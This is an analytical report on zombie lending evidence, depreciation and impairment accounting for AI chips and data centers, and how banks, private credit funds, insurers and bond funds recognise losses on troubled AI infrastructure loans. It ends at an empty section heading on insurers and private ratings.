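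The survey criticizes the Italian work for counting weak companies without checking whether they received a subsidy. This criticism is also only partly convincing. The Italian economists measured harm by whether healthy companies grew more slowly in places and industries that depended on weak banks, not by the number of zombies in an industry.

The US test for subsidized lending compares a company's total interest bill with its total debt. Convertible bonds pay low interest because holders can exchange them for shares, so a company that relies on them could look subsidized when it isn't. Caballero and colleagues allowed for convertible bonds in Japan. When they ran a similar test on US companies from 1995 to 2004, they found no significant harm to investment by healthy companies, though they had poor information about the US companies' debts.

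There is strong evidence that weak banks favor failing borrowers, and economists on both sides of this dispute have found it. This lending probably harms healthy competitors in some cases, but the size of the harm is much less certain. The harm seems to depend on whether those competitors wanted to expand.

### Did American lenders do the same?

American banks mostly did not hide bad loans. In *Zombie Lending to U.S. Firms*, Favara, Minoiu and Perez-Orive (2022) used confidential supervisory records from 2014 to 2019 and found few zombies, which they defined as heavily indebted companies with weak growth prospects. Most of these were in declining industries. When a company became a zombie, banks, including weakly capitalized ones, reduced their exposure to it, charged it higher interest and rated it as more likely to default.

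This can fit the evidence of evergreening from Faria-e-Castro and colleagues, because they compared banks with one another. The banks with the most at stake in a distressed company could be the most generous to it even while banks as a group were pulling back.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Favara and colleagues added data on syndicated loans, which several lenders make together, and used nearly random shocks to company profits. When a company's profitability deteriorated, unregulated lenders, unlike banks, made it more loans and charged less for them. Borrowers moved from banks to these lenders but still went bankrupt at an elevated rate.

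This is probably the most relevant study for private credit, but it does not show that the lenders were hiding losses. A fund that takes over a borrower from a bank has no old loan to protect. It may instead have misjudged the risk, or had too much money to invest and too few good borrowers. Showing evergreening would require evidence that funds were most generous to companies that already owed them money.

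*Zombie Lending Due to the Fear of Fire Sales* (2021) examines US companies that borrow against real estate. When property prices fell, lenders gave more credit to weak companies with a lot of property. The paper attributes this to lenders' fear that selling the property would push prices down further. Healthy companies facing these zombie companies invested less and earned lower profits.

### What made lenders stop?

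Inspections have the clearest measured effect. Portuguese supervisors examined banks' loans on site in 2012 and 2013, and the inspected banks became 20 percent less likely to refinance a zombie company. More of those borrowers then defaulted, as one would expect if the loans had been keeping them in business. In Italy, inspected banks reclassified more loans as bad, set aside more money against losses and shifted credit toward productive companies. Acharya and colleagues, who survey these results, note that supervisors can inspect only so many banks in such detail.

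New capital helped when banks received enough of it. Japan put public money into its banks from 1998, and those that reached adequate capital lent more to healthy companies. Banks that received too little increased their zombie lending, because they had more money to lend but the same reason to hide losses. The United States tested its largest banks more rigorously in 2009 and required those with a shortfall to raise capital, which may help explain why it later had a smaller share of zombies than most European countries. This comparison is weak evidence at best, since American and European banks differed in many other ways.

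Forcing banks to reveal losses can backfire if nobody replaces the lost capital. India's central bank reviewed the quality of its banks' assets in 2015 and gave them until March 2017 to set aside full reserves for the bad loans. Banks that were short of capital after the review lent more to zombie firms. Portugal's banks had reacted similarly when they had to meet a higher capital requirement. A loan review is therefore much more useful with a plan for who will supply the missing capital.

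Bankruptcy reform has a similar limit. India introduced a new bankruptcy law in 2016, and its stronger banks used it to take more distressed borrowers to court. Weak and state-owned banks made little use of it, so the overall effect was small. China had better results with specialized courts, which helped workers and capital move out of zombie companies. Governments have also set up "bad banks" to buy failing loans. These seem to have worked in Ireland and in the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, but in China and India they mostly moved the losses off the banks' balance sheets.

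### How much of this applies to AI?

Most of these studies average over hundreds or thousands of borrowers, many of them ageing companies in construction, retail or property. AI infrastructure has a few very large borrowers whose revenue is growing fast, so the regressions cannot predict how a particular loan to a neocloud will turn out. They are more useful for identifying which lenders are likely to be lenient.

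Capital has the most evidence behind it, so private credit funds' larger equity is a good reason to expect less zombie lending from them. Business ties are a reason to expect more. Japanese insurers evergreened loans within their own keiretsu and apparently not outside it, and AI has its own networks of companies that invest in, supply and lend to one another. A chip supplier that finances its own customer is closer to a keiretsu member, while an insurer whose only link to the borrower is a data center bond resembles a Japanese insurer lending outside its keiretsu.

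The harm to competitors would also differ. If lenders kept an unneeded neocloud running, its chips would stay on the market and push down the price of computing power. Rival operators would earn less and might cancel new sites, as in the example of the industry with too much capacity. AI developers that rent computing power would benefit from the lower price, which makes the overall harm harder to judge.

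The excess should also clear faster than it did in Japan, because old chips soon become uncompetitive. A lender could keep a construction company going for a decade by forgiving interest, but keeping a neocloud competitive for that long would require paying for new chips every few years. A lender that only wanted to avoid a loss might refuse. Buildings and power connections last much longer, so an oversupply of those could persist.

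Inspections would be the most natural remedy to reuse, since a well-capitalized fund's problem is more likely to be an overstated loan than a lack of equity. Bank supervisors have no general power to inspect a private fund's loans, but they can examine the banks that lend to the fund.

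## When must the owner of a data center or its chips record a loss?

A loan against a data center or its chips usually goes bad after the collateral has lost value, so the owner may have a loss to record before the lender does. Two sets of accounting rules determine when the owner records it. Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over the years the company expects to use it. Impairment rules require a write-down when the company can no longer expect to recover the asset's remaining value on its books.

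### Spreading the cost

A company that buys $1 billion of chips pays up front but spreads the expense over several years. Most large buyers use straight-line depreciation, which charges an equal share of the cost in each year of the asset's useful life, the period they expect to use it. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, puts the charge at $167 million a year over six years, $200 million over five and $333 million over three. The asset's book value is its cost minus the depreciation charged so far.

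Managers estimate the useful life, and a change to that estimate applies only to the years that follow. Suppose a company buys chips for 100 and spreads the cost evenly over six years. After two years, the book value is 66.7. If managers then decide that the chips will last only four years in total, they spread the 66.7 over the remaining two years, and the annual charge doubles from 16.7 to 33.3. The company does not restate its profit for the first two years, which was too high. Overestimating useful life therefore usually leads to higher expenses in later years rather than a single visible loss.

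US rules also let a company use one life for equipment whose parts wear out at different speeds, whereas international standards require separate depreciation for each significant part. Suppose 60 of the 100 pays for chips that last four years and 40 pays for racks and cooling that last eight. With separate depreciation, the company records an expense of 20 a year for the first four years, compared with 16.7 if it spreads the full 100 over six years. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, argues that this gap in the US rules, together with the treatment of changed estimates, should worry investors more than whether companies estimate honestly.

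### The US test for impairment

ASC 360, the US rule for property and equipment, does not require a company to test its assets every year. The company tests them after a triggering event, which is a sign that it may not recover the book value. Such signs include a sharp fall in the asset's market price, continuing losses, and a decision to retire the asset early. (Once a tenant records a lease, the lease asset goes through the same test.)

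The company then adds up the cash it expects from using the asset for the rest of its life and disposing of it. It does not discount that cash, so a dollar due in four years counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow, and it does not subtract interest on its debts. If the total is at least the book value, the company records no loss, even if a buyer would pay less than that for the asset. If the total is lower, the company writes the asset down to fair value, the price a buyer would pay.

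Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, notes that international rules discount the cash an asset is expected to generate. Under these rules, set out in IAS 36, a company compares the asset's book value with that discounted cash or the sale price after selling costs, whichever is higher.

The table uses the same chips, which are two years old and have a book value of 66.7. It assumes they would sell for 40 and uses a discount rate of 10 percent.

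| Expected cash a year, for four years | Total | Discounted value | Loss under US rules | Loss under IAS 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 88 | 69.7 | None | None |
| 18 | 72 | 57.1 | None | 9.6 |
| 16 | 64 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 15.9 |

The chips pass the US test as long as they bring in at least 16.7 a year, which equals their annual depreciation, so they can pass while earning nothing for the lenders or the owners. To avoid a loss under IAS 36, they must bring in about 21 a year. When the chips fail the US test, the loss can be larger, because the owner must write them down to their resale price. US accounts therefore tend to show a loss later and more suddenly.

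Someone who bought the chips for 40 and collected 18 a year would earn an annual return of about 28 percent. A price that low suggests that buyers are scarce or doubt the forecast. The US test still relies on the owner's forecast.

Even without a write-down, the loss would gradually show up in the owner's profits. Chips that bring in 18 a year and depreciate by 16.7 leave 1.3. If the owner had borrowed 60 at 8 percent, interest would be 4.8 a year, and the owner would report an annual loss of 3.5 on the chips.

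### Why a long life makes the test easier

The test counts cash only over the asset's remaining life. If the managers expected the chips to last three more years instead of four, cash of 18 a year would total 54, the chips would fail the test, and the loss would be 26.7. Assuming too long a useful life therefore lowers the annual depreciation charge and makes a write-down less likely.

The effect is much stronger for buildings. Suppose a data center building costs 100, the owner spreads the cost over 25 years, and after five years the book value is 80. The owner now expects 5 a year for the remaining 20 years. That totals 100, so the building passes, although the cash is worth only 42.6 at a 10 percent discount rate. With a 15-year life, the book value would be 66.7, the remaining ten years would bring in 50, and the building would fail. (Both cases ignore land and any sale at the end.)

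The US test is therefore slowest for buildings, which outside lenders have financed more than chips.

### Testing weak assets together with strong ones

Companies test for impairment on the smallest group of assets whose cash flows they can separate from those of the rest of the business, which is seldom a single chip. A weak asset's loss in value can therefore go unrecorded if the group is profitable.

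The chips that bring in 16 a year fail the test on their own. Suppose the company must test them together with other equipment that has a book value of 100 and brings in 35 a year for four years. The group's book value is 166.7 and its expected cash is 204, so it passes. Cash from the chips could fall to 6.7 a year before the group failed.

Companies often have good reasons to group assets this way. Rajgopal points out that Meta's chips generate cash jointly with its software, data and engineers, so nobody can easily assign a share of it to one chip. A hyperscaler may also run its own search and advertising services on the same machines as its cloud customers' work.

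The rule probably makes hyperscalers among the last to record a loss on AI chips, because they can group a failing site with profitable operations. A neocloud has fewer such operations, and a venture that owns one campus with one tenant has none. A neocloud could still argue for a larger group if it regularly moves customers between sites.

### What lives do companies use?

Sean compiled the current lives from annual reports, which group servers with network equipment and don't list AI chips separately. The date of Microsoft's last change comes from Hudson Labs, which summarizes company filings.

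| Company | Useful life of servers | Most recent change reported |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for some | Cut some from six to five in January 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Raised most to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None in its latest annual report |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Raised from four to six in July 2022 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five to six in January 2023 |

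Cooper says Oracle has also lengthened the useful lives it assumes for its equipment, and that lives of three or four years used to be common across these companies.

The changes had large effects on profit. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* quotes the figures from Amazon's filings. Amazon's move from four years to five for servers, and a similar change for network equipment, improved its 2022 result by $2.8 billion. The move to six years added $2.5 billion to net income in 2024. Returning some equipment to five years then reduced profit by $1.0 billion in 2025. Amazon attributed the shorter life to the faster pace of technology, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning".

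Meta lengthened the useful lives it assumes for most of its servers on the same day that Amazon shortened some of its own. The change added $2.59 billion to Meta's 2025 net income, or $1.00 a share, according to Meta's filing as quoted by Hudson Labs. Both companies could be right, because Amazon rents computing power to customers who may want the newest chips, while Meta can use its older chips for less demanding internal work. But outsiders can't check this, because neither company publishes the age and use of its chips.

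On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) instead extended the estimated useful lives of its buildings, both data centers and offices, from 15 to 25 years, citing its operating history. It expected the change to have a minimal effect on operating profit in the following year. The change had a larger effect on reported capital spending for 2026, which fell from $190 billion to $175 billion although planned investment stayed the same, as Fortune (2026) reported. A long lease covers a smaller part of a 25-year life than of a 15-year one, so more of Microsoft's leases will count as operating leases, which its capital spending figure excludes.

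### Burry's accusation

In late 2025, Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of depreciating their chips over too many years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Critics like Burry think a chip's useful life is closer to three years than six.

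The estimate comes to about $59 billion a year across several companies. That is a lot, but Microsoft alone reported more than $155 billion of operating profit in the year to June 2026. The dispute is mainly about when depreciation reduces profits. If Burry is right, the missing depreciation will appear later, as higher charges or as losses on chips that companies retire early.

Companies publish their estimates of chips' useful lives, along with the effect on profit, so "fraud" is a poor description of them. In the companies' defense, Cooper adds that those with different replacement plans can properly use different lives for the same chip, and that a company that plans to sell its chips after three years should subtract the expected sale price before it spreads the cost. Cooper also points out that managers who choose overlong lives must later explain the reversal to investors.

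That last argument is weaker for a company that is growing fast, because the profits from its many new chips largely hide the higher charges on its few old ones. Zeoli (2026) calculates in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that if a company's stock of chips grows by 50 percent a year, 61 percent of its chips will be two years old or younger. Managers could therefore avoid an awkward explanation for as long as they kept expanding.

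### How long do the chips last?

Few chips seem to break. Operators at a US supercomputing center tracked 448 of Nvidia's A100 chips (introduced in 2020) for 895 days and 608 of its H100s (introduced in 2022) for 146 days, and replaced six cards in total. Zeoli converts this to yearly replacement rates of 0.36 percent for the A100 and 0.82 percent for the H100. The H100 rate is based on only about two replacements, so the true rate could easily be several times higher, but that would still be low.

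A widely repeated 9 percent failure rate comes from Meta, which recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s. Zeoli objects that Meta counted interruptions to its work, and that a restart fixes most memory errors. Google's cloud also kept some P100s available until September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's kept the V100 available until eight years after its launch. Those dates mark the end of the service, so most of the chips may have been retired earlier.

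A working chip can still be a poor asset if the price of its computing power has collapsed. Zeoli gives these prices for an hour on one H100:

| Date | Type of price | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Rental | Over $8 |
| Mid-2024 | Spot | $4.77 |
| Early 2025 | Spot | $3.60 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 |
| September 2026 | Spot | $2.75 |

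Rents fell steeply and then partly recovered, which largely explains why some reports described a collapse in chip rents while CoreWeave's chief executive claimed they were rising. The A100 has a longer price record. Amazon's cloud launched it at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and it now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18 percent a year. It costs about $0.40 an hour to run, so it still brings in cash. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that lasts until 2029.

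Resale prices would test book values more directly, but the market for used AI chips is thin. Rajgopal warns that resale prices rise in shortages and fall in gluts, and that specialized equipment can sell for far less than it is worth to its owner.

We can use these rents to estimate whether an H100 would have passed the US test near the low point. Zeoli assumes that a chip bought in late 2023 cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and that customers use it 70 percent of the time. Two years later, its book value would be about $26,700. If the owner expected to rent it out at $1.70 an hour for four more years, the cash after running costs would total about $31,900, and the chip would pass. If the owner instead expected rents to fall by 18 percent a year, as they have for the A100, the total would be about $21,900, and the chip would fail.

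By March 2026, the chip would have passed the impairment test under either forecast. An owner that wrote it down in October could not have reversed the loss under US rules, whereas IAS 36 requires a reversal when the value recovers. So US managers have a legitimate reason to hesitate before recording a loss when prices are this unstable. Many chips are also rented out under longer contracts at older prices, so a fall in current rents would affect their income only after those contracts end.

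### Is it enough that old chips still work?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. A company can also train its models on the newest chips and use older ones for less demanding work, such as answering users' questions or ranking advertisements. The A100's record supports this defense.

Rajgopal accepts that old chips still work but denies that this proves the accounting is right or the investment worthwhile. A company might depreciate a chip sensibly and still earn less from it than investors could have earned elsewhere. A shortage of electricity can also shorten a chip's economic life. If a site has no spare power, a newer chip could do much more work with the electricity an old one uses, so the owner may replace the old chip while it still earns more than it costs to run.

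The timing of the income matters too. On Zeoli's figures, the H100 bought in late 2023 brought in $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, which together cover its cost. It should bring in about $12,000 a year in its fourth through sixth years. Straight-line depreciation charges $6,667 every year, so the owner's reported profit on the chip falls from $25,800 in the first year to $5,300 in the last.

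Zeoli would prefer a method that charges more in the early years. The textbook version, sum-of-years-digits, would charge $11,400 in the first year and $1,900 in the sixth. The total would be the same, but the yearly charges would follow the income more closely. For a stock of chips that grows by 50 percent a year, straight-line depreciation equals 31 percent of the cash the chips bring in after running costs. That share would be 40 percent if the stock stopped growing. A slowdown in building would therefore cut reported profit margins even if every chip kept working and no customer left.

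This example starts with the unusually high rents of 2023. A chip that cost the same but earned $2.35 an hour from the start would need more than three years to recover its cost. Buyers in 2025 and 2026 can absorb a much smaller further fall in rents than the first H100 buyers could.

### Gartner's $3.5 trillion

In October 2026 the research firm Gartner (2026) estimated that over $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure will be at risk of write-downs by the end of 2030 unless companies slow their spending. *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026) explains the method. Gartner expects nearly $1 trillion of spending in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover that spending and its financing costs and earn a 12 percent return, but Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion.

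The resulting gap of $4.9 trillion led to headlines such as *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). But about $1.5 trillion of the required revenue is for financing costs and the 12 percent return. Equipment that companies buy in 2029 or 2030 will also keep bringing in revenue for years after the period counted. Gartner expects that owners might reach a 12 percent return by the end of 2032 at the earliest.

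Under US rules, an owner does not have to record an impairment just because its chips earn less than a 12 percent return. Chips that cost 100 and last six years must bring in 24.3 a year to earn 12 percent, but only 16.7 a year to pass the US impairment test. If they bring in an amount between those two figures, the investment is disappointing but the owner records no loss.

The $3.5 trillion is also very large compared with what would be left to write down. Suppose companies spend $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.5 trillion in each of the next four years, and depreciate all of it over six years. They would still have a little over $4 trillion of these assets on their books at the end of 2030 (somewhat more if they depreciate buildings over longer periods). Writing off $3.5 trillion of that would mean treating most of the world's AI infrastructure as nearly worthless. Gartner's figure makes more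 sense as the value of assets that companies might have to test than as a forecast of their losses.

Other parts of the method may make the estimate too low. The method counts revenue, but owners must use some of that revenue to pay for electricity and staff, and Gartner expects less than half of AI revenue to go to companies that own much of the infrastructure. But Meta may recover the cost of its chips through better advertising, and a count of AI revenue could easily miss that gain.

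The forecast also assumes that companies keep spending regardless of income. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in July that the company could slow its chip purchases if demand weakened, because chips have short lead times and account for most of the cost. A company that has signed 15-year leases or borrowed to build has less freedom to cut spending.

Gartner also predicts that more than 80 percent of neoclouds will lose their independence by 2030. A takeover could reveal losses missing from the seller's accounts, because the buyer records the assets it acquires at their current fair value.

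### Write-downs so far

Companies have reported losses far smaller than Gartner's figure. Amazon's decision to retire some servers and network equipment early cost it $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. Deep Quarry, a newsletter on company filings, reports that Amazon expected the decision to reduce its 2025 operating profit by another $0.6 billion. These losses came from faster depreciation and related charges, not a failed impairment test, and Amazon did not say how much of the equipment was for AI.

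In November 2026, Scott (2026) reported in *SoftBank's $3.7 Billion Write-Down Signals Deeper Pain Ahead For Neocloud Sector* that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had recorded a much larger loss on power generation equipment. The headline's link to neoclouds is an investor's interpretation. Power equipment can lose value for reasons unrelated to AI demand, such as when a project is delayed or the buyer paid too much. Microsoft also reported impairment charges in mid-2026, but they were in its Xbox games business.

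The simplest explanation for so few losses is that AI equipment has held its value since rents recovered. Hood said in July that demand still exceeded supply. But the US rules would produce few write-downs even if many projects were earning poor returns, so having so few is weak evidence that the investments are sound.

### Do managers delay write-downs?

Accounting researchers have found some evidence that managers' incentives affect when companies record losses. Most of it comes from studies of goodwill, the extra amount a company records when it buys another for more than the value of its separate assets. In *Accounting Discretion in Fair Value Estimates*, Anne Beatty and Joseph Weber (2006) found that loan terms and bonus plans affected whether managers took losses early or put them off when applying a new US goodwill rule. In *Evidence on the Use of Unverifiable Estimates in Required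 Goodwill Impairment*, Karthik Ramanna and Ross Watts (2012) studied companies whose market values suggested that they should write goodwill down. The pattern of write-offs matched some of the managers' private incentives, and the researchers could not confirm the more favorable explanation that managers knew of good prospects that investors had missed.

Goodwill is harder to value than a chip with a market rent, so managers probably have less freedom in valuing chips. Edward Riedl's *An Examination of Long-Lived Asset Impairments* (2004), the closest study to the AI case, compared write-offs before and after the United States adopted the predecessor of ASC 360 in 1995. Under the new rule, write-offs followed economic conditions less closely and were more often "big baths", in which a company records large losses all at once in a year that is already bad.

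The earlier example suggests why a company might want to take a large write-down. If it writes its chips down from 66.7 to 40, annual depreciation falls from 16.7 to 10, and chips that bring in 16 a year go from losing 0.7 a year to earning 6. A new chief executive can blame the write-down on the previous one and report better results afterwards. So managers may delay losses for years and then record more than they need to.

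Loan terms may give AI companies less reason to delay write-downs than they gave the companies in these studies. CoreWeave's older chip loans value the collateral with a fixed formula based on purchase price, so a write-down in the accounts would probably not breach the loans' collateral test. A write-down may not reduce bonuses much either if they depend on adjusted profit, since Cooper notes that companies may leave losses on retired equipment out of that figure. For a hyperscaler, the bigger deterrent is probably the share price, because a write-down on last year's chips would make investors doubt the value of the similar chips it is still buying.

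## When must the lenders record a loss?

A data center's owner can pass the impairment test while its lenders already face a loss, and a write-down by the owner doesn't require the lenders to record a loss. Each kind of lender follows its own rules. Banks estimate the losses they expect, private credit funds estimate the price a loan would fetch, and bond funds use market prices. US life insurers mostly keep a loan at its original value until a loss is probable.

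### One troubled loan in four sets of accounts

Suppose a bank, a private credit fund, a life insurer and a bond fund have each lent $100 million to the owner of a data center. The bond fund holds its share as traded bonds. Interest is 9 percent a year, and the full $400 million falls due in two years. The tenant, an AI start-up, announces that it will leave on that date. Until then it will keep paying rent, so the owner will keep paying interest.

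If the owner finds another tenant, it can refinance and repay everyone in full. If it doesn't, the empty building will sell for $280 million and each lender will get back $70 million. The chances are even, so each lender can expect $85 million on average.

US banks follow ASC 326, better known as CECL (current expected credit losses). From the day it makes a loan, a bank sets aside an allowance for the money it does not expect to collect over the loan's life. Any increase in the allowance reduces the bank's profit. Here the allowance should be $15 million, ignoring discounting, even though the borrower has never missed a payment.

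The estimate depends on how optimistic the bank is. A bank that put the odds of finding a tenant at 80 percent would set aside only $6 million. One that left the loan in a pool of ordinary commercial mortgages might set aside $1 million. The OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and NCUA, which supervise US banks and credit unions, tell banks to move a loan out of its pool once its risks differ from the others'. But their joint *Interagency Policy Statement on Allowances for Credit Losses (Revised April 2023)* (2023) also accepts that allowances involve "a high degree of management judgment". Banks use past losses for years too distant to forecast, according to Deloitte's *Current Expected Credit Losses*. Past losses are a poor guide for data centers because few of these loans have lasted long enough to produce a record.

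The US rule does stop a bank from delaying a loss by assuming that it will extend the loan and that the borrower will recover in the extra years, unless the contract already gives the borrower a right to extend. Once the bank has granted an extension, it uses the new due date. In 2022, the US standard-setter dropped its separate accounting rules for concessions to struggling borrowers, although banks must still disclose such concessions.

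Banks in most other large economies use IFRS 9, which has three stages. For a healthy loan, the bank counts only losses from defaults that might happen in the next 12 months. If the chance of such a default is 5 percent, the allowance is $1.5 million. Once the risk of default has risen significantly, the bank must count losses over the loan's whole life, and the allowance rises to $15 million. In the last stage, for loans in serious trouble, the bank also calculates interest income on the loan's value minus the allowance, so it would report $7.65 million a year instead of $9 million.

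A bank that wants to delay therefore gains most by keeping the loan in the first stage. Under IFRS 9, it must presume that risk has risen significantly once a payment is more than 30 days late, though it can argue otherwise (PKF's *IFRS 9 expected credit losses*). The start-up's announcement should be enough by itself to show that risk has risen, but a reluctant bank could point to the borrower's perfect payment record. The older international rule made delay easier. It required evidence of a trigger event, and lenders often waited for an actual default, according to *IFRS 9 Financial Instruments* (2014), a summary by the IASB, the board that writes international accounting standards.

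Private credit funds report their loans at fair value. In principle this is stricter than the banks' rule, since a buyer would want compensation for risk on top of the expected loss. But there is no buyer to set a price, so the manager estimates the value with a model, often only once a quarter. Under the US rule, ASC 820, most private loans are Level 3, which means their valuations rely on assumptions that can't be checked against market prices.

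The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators internationally. Its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) describes how a fund usually values a loan when the borrower is still paying. The fund discounts the promised payments at the return a buyer would demand. If buyers of the example loan now want 12 percent instead of 9, the loan is worth $94.9 million, and at 15 percent it is worth $90.2 million. If the manager uses the 12 percent rate but counts the average repayment of $85 million rather than the promised $100 million, the loan is worth $83.0 million. Treating the loan as sound therefore adds almost $12 million to its value.

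US life insurers follow accounting rules set by state regulators. An insurer generally carries a bond or rated note at its original value, adjusted for any premium or discount, unless the note is in the lowest of six quality classes. It writes the note down to fair value only when it will probably not collect everything due. If the odds of a loss are even, the loss isn't probable, so the insurer still reports $100 million. A credit downgrade can raise the capital the insurer must hold before it records a loss. Before various adjustments, it must hold roughly $1.5 million for a note rated BBB and $9.5 million for one rated B. European insurers mostly value their assets at or near market prices under their capital rules.

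A bond fund that lets investors leave daily must value its holdings daily. If traders cut the price to 80 cents on the dollar after the tenant's announcement, the fund reports its holding at $80 million that evening. Its manager has little say unless the bond hasn't traded, in which case someone must estimate a price. The market may overreact, so a price of 80 isn't necessarily more accurate than a careful estimate of 85.

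| Lender | Strict estimate | Lenient estimate | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, US rules | $85 million | $94 million | The odds of finding a tenant |
| Bank, IFRS 9 | $85 million | $98.5 million | Whether risk has risen significantly |
| Private credit fund | $83 million | $95 million | Whether to value the promised or the likely payments |
| US life insurer | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing, until a loss is probable |
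| Bond fund | $80 million | $80 million | Nothing, while the bonds trade |

### How can a private lender postpone a default?

Suppose private funds hold the whole loan, and two years later the building is empty. The owner cannot pay $36 million a year in interest, let alone repay the $400 million. A default would make it hard for the funds to keep valuing the loan as sound, but they can avoid one.

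The funds might move the due date back two years and accept payment in kind, which adds the interest to the debt. The borrower owes no cash during those two years, and the debt grows to $475 million. The funds can report $75 million of interest income they have not received, unless they put the loan on non-accrual, which means they stop counting interest they doubt they will collect. If the building then sells for $280 million, the shortfall is $195 million instead of $120 million.

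Lenders can deal with broken covenants even more easily. If a borrower has promised to earn at least 1.2 times its interest bill and fails to, the lenders can waive the requirement, which officially returns the borrower to good standing.

Fresh equity is different because the owner puts in cash. An owner that pays a year's interest with its own money probably believes that the building will recover. The payment is weaker evidence of that belief if the same firm manages both the owner and the lender, because the firm might pay partly to protect the reported value of its own loan. Many large managers of private equity and private credit could be in this position.

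Payment in kind is sometimes harmless too. A data center under construction earns no rent, so lenders may agree from the start to add the interest to the debt until the tenant moves in. A switch to payment in kind partway through the loan is more worrying. The Financial Stability Board reports that about 12 percent of private loans use payment in kind, and about half of those use an option to switch later. It cites Rintamaki and Steffen, who studied US business development companies (BDCs) and found that borrowers using this option were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to fall behind in the next quarter, from a base of 3 percent. Most borrowers that switched did not fall behind in that quarter.

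Use of payment in kind has roughly doubled since 2022 (Wealth Professional's *Private credit's retail boom is making regulators nervous*), but that may be changing, because lenders have begun to move away from it (PYMNTS's *Private Credit Firms Pull Back From Payment-In-Kind Perks*, 2026).

Default rates depend heavily on whether they include rescues. In one set of figures cited by the Financial Stability Board, about 1 percent of private loans defaulted outright over a year, but about 5 percent did when the count included "selective defaults", in which the lender in effect bails out the borrower. About four fifths of the defaults in the broader count were therefore rescues. That share could be a sign of widespread zombie lending, but secrecy is probably not the main reason for the rescues, because the rate including them was similar for risky public debt, where prices are visible.

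More recent figures are worse. Noto (2026) reported in *Fed Rate Hike Squeezes an Already Stressed Private Credit Sector* that a measure of private credit defaults reached a record 6.3 percent in August 2026. If lenders really are granting payment in kind less often, some of that rise could reflect existing problems that payment in kind had hidden.

### Is the trouble in AI loans?

Very little of this evidence concerns AI infrastructure. The Financial Stability Board defines private credit as direct lending to medium-sized companies, which leaves out many loans to companies set up to own a single data center. The best-known failures of late 2025 were First Brands, which made auto parts, and Tricolor, which lent to car buyers with poor credit. Fraud may have played a part in both.

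Much of the recent worry is about private funds' loans to software companies. Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Stress in global private credit markets*, explain that investors fear AI will destroy some of these companies' business. Octus' *One in five BDC loans marked below 90 falls into nonaccrual*, which compares 174 funds, also finds that stress is growing in funds that lend to software and larger companies, not across the whole market. Software loans could go bad if AI succeeds, whereas data center loans are more likely to go bad if it disappoints. A fund that holds both has some protection, though a general fall in technology spending would hurt both.

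AI loans are also young. AI-related sectors made up 34 percent of private credit deals in 2025, compared with an average of 17 percent over the previous five years. Most of those loans have years to run before the borrower must refinance, so a low default rate among them would be weak evidence of how they will eventually perform. The high default rate among older corporate loans is also weak evidence of that. The corporate loans are better evidence of how private lenders behave under stress.

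### How reliable are private funds' valuations?

BDCs publish the value of each loan they hold, so outsiders can compare the values different funds report for the same loan. PIMCO's *Daily pricing is not daily liquidity* estimates that 83 percent of loans held by at least two BDCs have values within two points of each other, where 100 points is full value. Some differ by five or ten points. PIMCO manages a lot of traded bonds and competes with private lenders for investors' money, but its figure is fairly favorable to private lenders.

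Managers' agreement on loan values is less reassuring than it looks, because most loans are healthy and are valued near 100 cents on the dollar, where agreement is easy. The disagreements that matter concern the troubled minority. When the online retailer Thrasio was struggling, Bain Capital valued its loans at 65 cents on the dollar, a BlackRock fund at 71 and Oaktree at 79, according to FA Magazine's *Flawed Valuations Threaten $1.7 Trillion Private Credit Boom*. *Private Credit*, by the rating agency KBRA, argues that critics read too much into isolated cases like this one. That is a fair objection to judging the whole industry by Thrasio, but even funds that agree could all be too optimistic.

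Share prices give an outside estimate of what the loans are worth. Over about ten months, some prominent BDCs listed on the stock market lost more than 20 percent of their value, while the same managers' unlisted funds, which owned many of the same loans, reported no such stress (Morningstar's *Ignoring Reality or Overreacting?*). The gap overstates the disagreement about the loans, because the listed funds have borrowed. If a fund has $100 of loans and $50 of debt, its shareholders' stake is $50. A 20 percent fall in its shares is then a $10 loss, which implies that investors think the loans are worth about 10 percent less. Part of the fall could also reflect lower expected dividends or dislike of the sector.

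Reported values had moved much less. Webull's *BDC Stocks Signal Growing Doubts Over Private Credit Valuations* quotes an analyst, Karoui, who saw "limited evidence of a meaningful markdown" more than two quarters after investors began withdrawing money. The gap between the values BDCs reported and the prices of traded company loans had widened. This suggests a delay in recording losses, although the traded loans are not identical to the BDCs' loans and their prices also fall for reasons other than expected losses.

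Evidence from individual loans is mixed. Octus found that about one in five loans valued below 90 went on non-accrual within 15 months, so managers often lower a loan's value before they stop counting interest. Dubitsky, in the investor newsletter *Warning*, found ten cases across six BDCs in which a fund valued a loan at 100 although the borrower had defaulted on another loan. Ten cases is very few, and a loan with first claim on good collateral can still be worth 100 after a junior loan has failed. The figures suggest that private funds tend to recognize trouble gradually, but they don't establish that managers knew of larger losses and hid them.

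### Insurers and private ratings

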